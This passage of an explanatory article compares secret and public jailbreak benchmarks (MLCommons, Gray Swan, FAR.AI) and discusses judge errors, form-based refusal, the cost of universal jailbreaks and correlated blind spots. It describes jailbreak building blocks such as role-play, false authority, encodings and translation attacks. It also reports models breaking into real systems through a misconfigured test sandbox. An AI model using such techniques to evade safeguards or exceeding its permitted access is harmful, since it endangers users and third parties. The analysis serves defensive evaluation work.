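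On replies that people had also labeled, the judge called 37.9% of the safe ones unsafe and 16.4% of the unsafe ones safe. If those rates held for the whole benchmark, even a system that never gave an unsafe reply would score 37.9% unsafe, about twice the 18.65% that Maple and colleagues measured under attack. The labeled replies must therefore have been unusually hard to judge, and nobody can use these error rates to correct the published scores. Maple and colleagues also warn against treating the scores as precise.

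### Secret attacks, published methods

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for withholding the attack list. Developers could train on known prompts and raise their scores without making their systems more robust, and working attacks could help people misuse models, especially open ones that nobody can patch centrally. MLCommons therefore keeps the attack names, prompts and code secret, as well as the judge's component models and instructions. It also withholds each system's results by hazard and by attack type.

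The benchmark still covers only known methods. MLCommons took its twelve attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and dropped one from the results because the judge couldn't handle it. The attacks cover all eight categories of a taxonomy that MLCommons has published, so developers can prepare for every category even though they can't see the prompts. That preparation is worthwhile, but a good score afterwards is little evidence of resistance to an unpublished method. The test also leaves out longer conversations and agents, and therefore most prompt injection.

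The benchmark is only partly secret. The 264 plain requests come from a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts, so a developer could have trained on them. MLCommons intends to switch to its private set in future versions.

### Three systems that did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave unsafe replies less often to the attacks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't yet say why. The systems may be robust, they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or they may recognize the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. The judge may also have misread disguised replies as safe.

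A system unaffected by the disguise would respond much as it did to the plain request, so robustness alone would explain a gap near zero better than a negative one. Chance could account for a small negative gap. Each system answered only 264 plain requests, so a baseline of 11% has a margin of error of nearly four points. The choice of requests may also have lowered the gaps a little, because Maple and colleagues kept only requests whose plain wording had drawn unsafe replies from at least two of 12 systems.

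Refusing prompts because of their form would be a kind of overfitting, since it would stop the published attack methods but fail against a new one. It would still improve a system's Resilience Gap. A system that refused every rewritten prompt would have a negative gap as large as its baseline rate of unsafe replies.

To test for this, one could put harmless requests into the same disguises. With the film magazine's chatbot, a tester would keep the grandmother and the bedtime story but ask who directed the film. The pair of replies helps to separate the explanations:

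| Disguised harmful request | Disguised harmless request | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Correct answer | The system recognizes the harmful content |
| Refusal | Refusal | The system reacts to the form |
| Confused reply | Confused reply | The system doesn't understand the disguised request |

Since some systems refuse harmless requests anyway, the measure of interest is the increase:

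F = P(refusal | harmless, disguised) − P(refusal | harmless, plain)

The tester would then repeat the experiment with newly invented disguises. A system should lose much of its protection if it relies on form, but keep it if it recognizes the content. People would also need to read a sample of the replies the judge rated safe.

Maple and colleagues say they may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future. They suggest that refusing prompts because of their form might do users little harm. That is plausible for prompts that order a model to drop its rules, but less so for role-play, which many people use for harmless purposes.

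### Giving each developer a different share

According to Dziemian and colleagues (2026) in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Gray Swan gave each developer in the competition the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the British and American government institutes all the attacks. It released the test environment and the 95 attacks on Qwen to the public, and others can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark for them. Dziemian and colleagues explain that Gray Swan held back the other attacks to keep the benchmark usable for later evaluations.

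This policy gives developers partly different attacks to train on, which should make their defenses a little less alike. However, in the replay, attacks that had beaten the most robust model usually worked on the others too. The developer of a weaker model may never receive those attacks if nobody tried them on its model during the competition.

Gray Swan planned to renew the test every quarter with new scenarios and models, but has done so more often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026, then in April, June, July and August. Frequent renewal limits how much a developer gains by memorizing old attacks, but it makes scores harder to compare over time, because a lower attack success rate could mean safer models, harder scenarios or less skilled participants. Replaying some held-out attacks in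 every round would help distinguish these causes. Renewal may also add less variety than it seems to, since 50 people accounted for most of the activity in the first competition and some may keep returning with the same habits.

### A price instead of a pass rate

FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates how much an attacker would have to spend. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as disguises that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

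Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, including role-play framings, appeals to false authority and encodings. Most came from public sources, but the team usually adapted them because they expected developers to have patched widely circulated prompts. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They tried each combination on eight requests per field, and only those that did well were tested on 24 and then 72.

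| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The average is the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. For Grok, that comes to about $3,700 divided by 63. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of searching until the first success:

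cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

They assume an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests and makes about 100 attempts only with those that look promising. They also adjust for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten different tricks do. By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs between $102 and $206, depending on the field, except in biology, where no random combination was universal for any of the four models.

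Where the search found no successful attack, Timm and colleagues report a minimum cost of $14,200 per field. They reason that if 1,000 random draws contain no success, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three combinations in 1,000 work. This minimum applies to someone who searches the same collection at random. The study left out attacks that adapt to the target. Someone with a better idea might pay much less, though an attacker without FAR.AI's software might pay more.

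A price is easier to compare with a real attacker's resources than a pass rate, and it can distinguish between two models that both eventually fail. But using prices doesn't prevent saturation. Two of the four models already have the minimum value in every field, so the leaderboard can't rank them against each other without stronger attacks.

### What secrecy fixes and what it costs

Secrecy helps against overfitting, because developers can't train on prompts they have never seen. It also makes a shared suite's gaps harder for attackers to target. But developers who use the same suite still have those gaps in common, because Popov and Littlewood's formula applies whether or not anyone can read the suite.

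A secret test may still leave defenses less alike than a public one would, because developers who receive only an overall grade don't know which prompts got through. They are less likely to make the same patches, but the test also does little to help them improve their products. It can still lead most buyers to choose the same top-graded guardrail.

Testing a closed model can also expose the secret prompts, because they are sent to the company that hosts the model, which could record them. A benchmark meant to cover closed models, like the one from MLCommons, will need agreements about what those companies may keep.

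The main scientific drawback is that outsiders can't repeat the work. MLCommons hides the judge's configuration so that developers can't tune their systems to it, but the choice of judge can decide the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small open models. A judge that looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful, while a language model with detailed criteria counted 2.7%. For one of the models, 31 of 50 replies only translated the request back into English. MLCommons uses a more careful judge than a list of phrases, but readers who doubt its verdicts can't rescore the replies.

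Maple and colleagues do disclose mistakes that outsiders could hardly have found. One of the eight systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also used to generate one of the attacks and to select the strongest settings for others, so the benchmark may exaggerate that model's weakness. MLCommons keeps full records for authorized auditors and researchers. The only outside review of the attacks it has mentioned so far was by one of its own member organizations. A review by someone with no stake in the benchmark would be more convincing.

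Small deployers have the least access. FAR.AI offers its unredacted report to government bodies, safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers, but the list doesn't include small deployers such as a regional hospital with a chatbot. MLCommons plans to offer its benchmark as a service, which could help if the price is low. Even then, the hospital would need to see some of the failures to fix them. Public corpora remain useful for that, and a secret test can check the system afterwards.

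### One evaluator, several developers

Secret tests usually need an outside organization to run them, and a few such organizations may serve most of the leading developers. In 2026 an error at one of them, Irregular, affected several companies. Irregular builds simulated networks where developers test how well their models can carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment gave them access.

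Meta confirmed on August 6 that one of its models had behaved similarly (Osmonbekov 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Its spokesperson also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public cases to a single scenario, in which an invented company happened to share its name with a real website, but Anthropic had described three scenarios. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward complained that outsiders could not check anything in Irregular's account.

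These incidents were failures of a shared supplier, like CrowdStrike's faulty update. The models were acting as attackers, and no defense missed an attack because of a gap in a common test, so the incidents are not evidence about attack corpora.

### A different part of the pool for each deployer

A testing organization could give each deployer a different random part of a large secret pool of attacks. In the earlier invented example, each suite had a 60% chance of covering a family of attacks, and covering it cut a defense's failure rate from 50% to 5%. If the pool contains 90% of all families and each deployer receives a random two-thirds of those, each deployer still has a 60% chance of covering a given family.

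| Arrangement | A given deployer fails | Two given deployers both fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared suite | 23% | 10.2% | about 4 in 10,000 |
| Random parts of one pool | 23% | 6.1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Separate suites | 23% | 5.3% | about 4 in 10 million |
| The whole pool for everyone | 9.5% | 2.7% | about 1 in 10,000 |

Giving each deployer a random part of the pool removes most of the extra risk that two deployers fail together. It does much less to reduce the risk that all ten fail at once, because that happens mainly when a family of attacks is missing from the pool altogether. Reducing that risk further would require adding new kinds of attack to the pool or drawing on several pools.

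As with Popov and Littlewood's two suites, every deployer would do better to run the whole pool if it could afford to. Giving each deployer a random part of the pool makes sense when testing is expensive or the organization worries about leaks. If one deployer's prompts turn up online, the rest of the pool is still secret, and the selection of prompts may identify who leaked them.

The organization would have to draw whole families of attacks at random, because drawing single prompts would do little to vary deployers' blind spots. If each deployer got a random half of the prompts, its chance of receiving none from a family of ten would be only about 1 in 1,000, so nearly all deployers would cover the same families.

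FAR.AI's collection has the same problem. Two deployers who each drew 1,000 of its 100 million combinations would almost certainly share none, but both sets would use the same 67 building blocks. A random draw can still be informative about those blocks. In Timm and colleagues' study, random and expert combinations produced almost identical rankings of Grok's and Gemini's weak spots, with a correlation of 0.93 across ten model-field pairs.

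Testing each defense on a different part of the set also makes scores harder to compare. If two defenses each let through 20% of attacks on average, and each is tested on its own random 264 prompts, their scores could differ by nearly seven points through chance alone. Drawing whole families of attacks would widen the difference, because some families are harder than others. A buyer or regulator who wants to rank products would therefore need to test them all on the same attacks, and everyone who relied on the ranking would again share any gap in that set.
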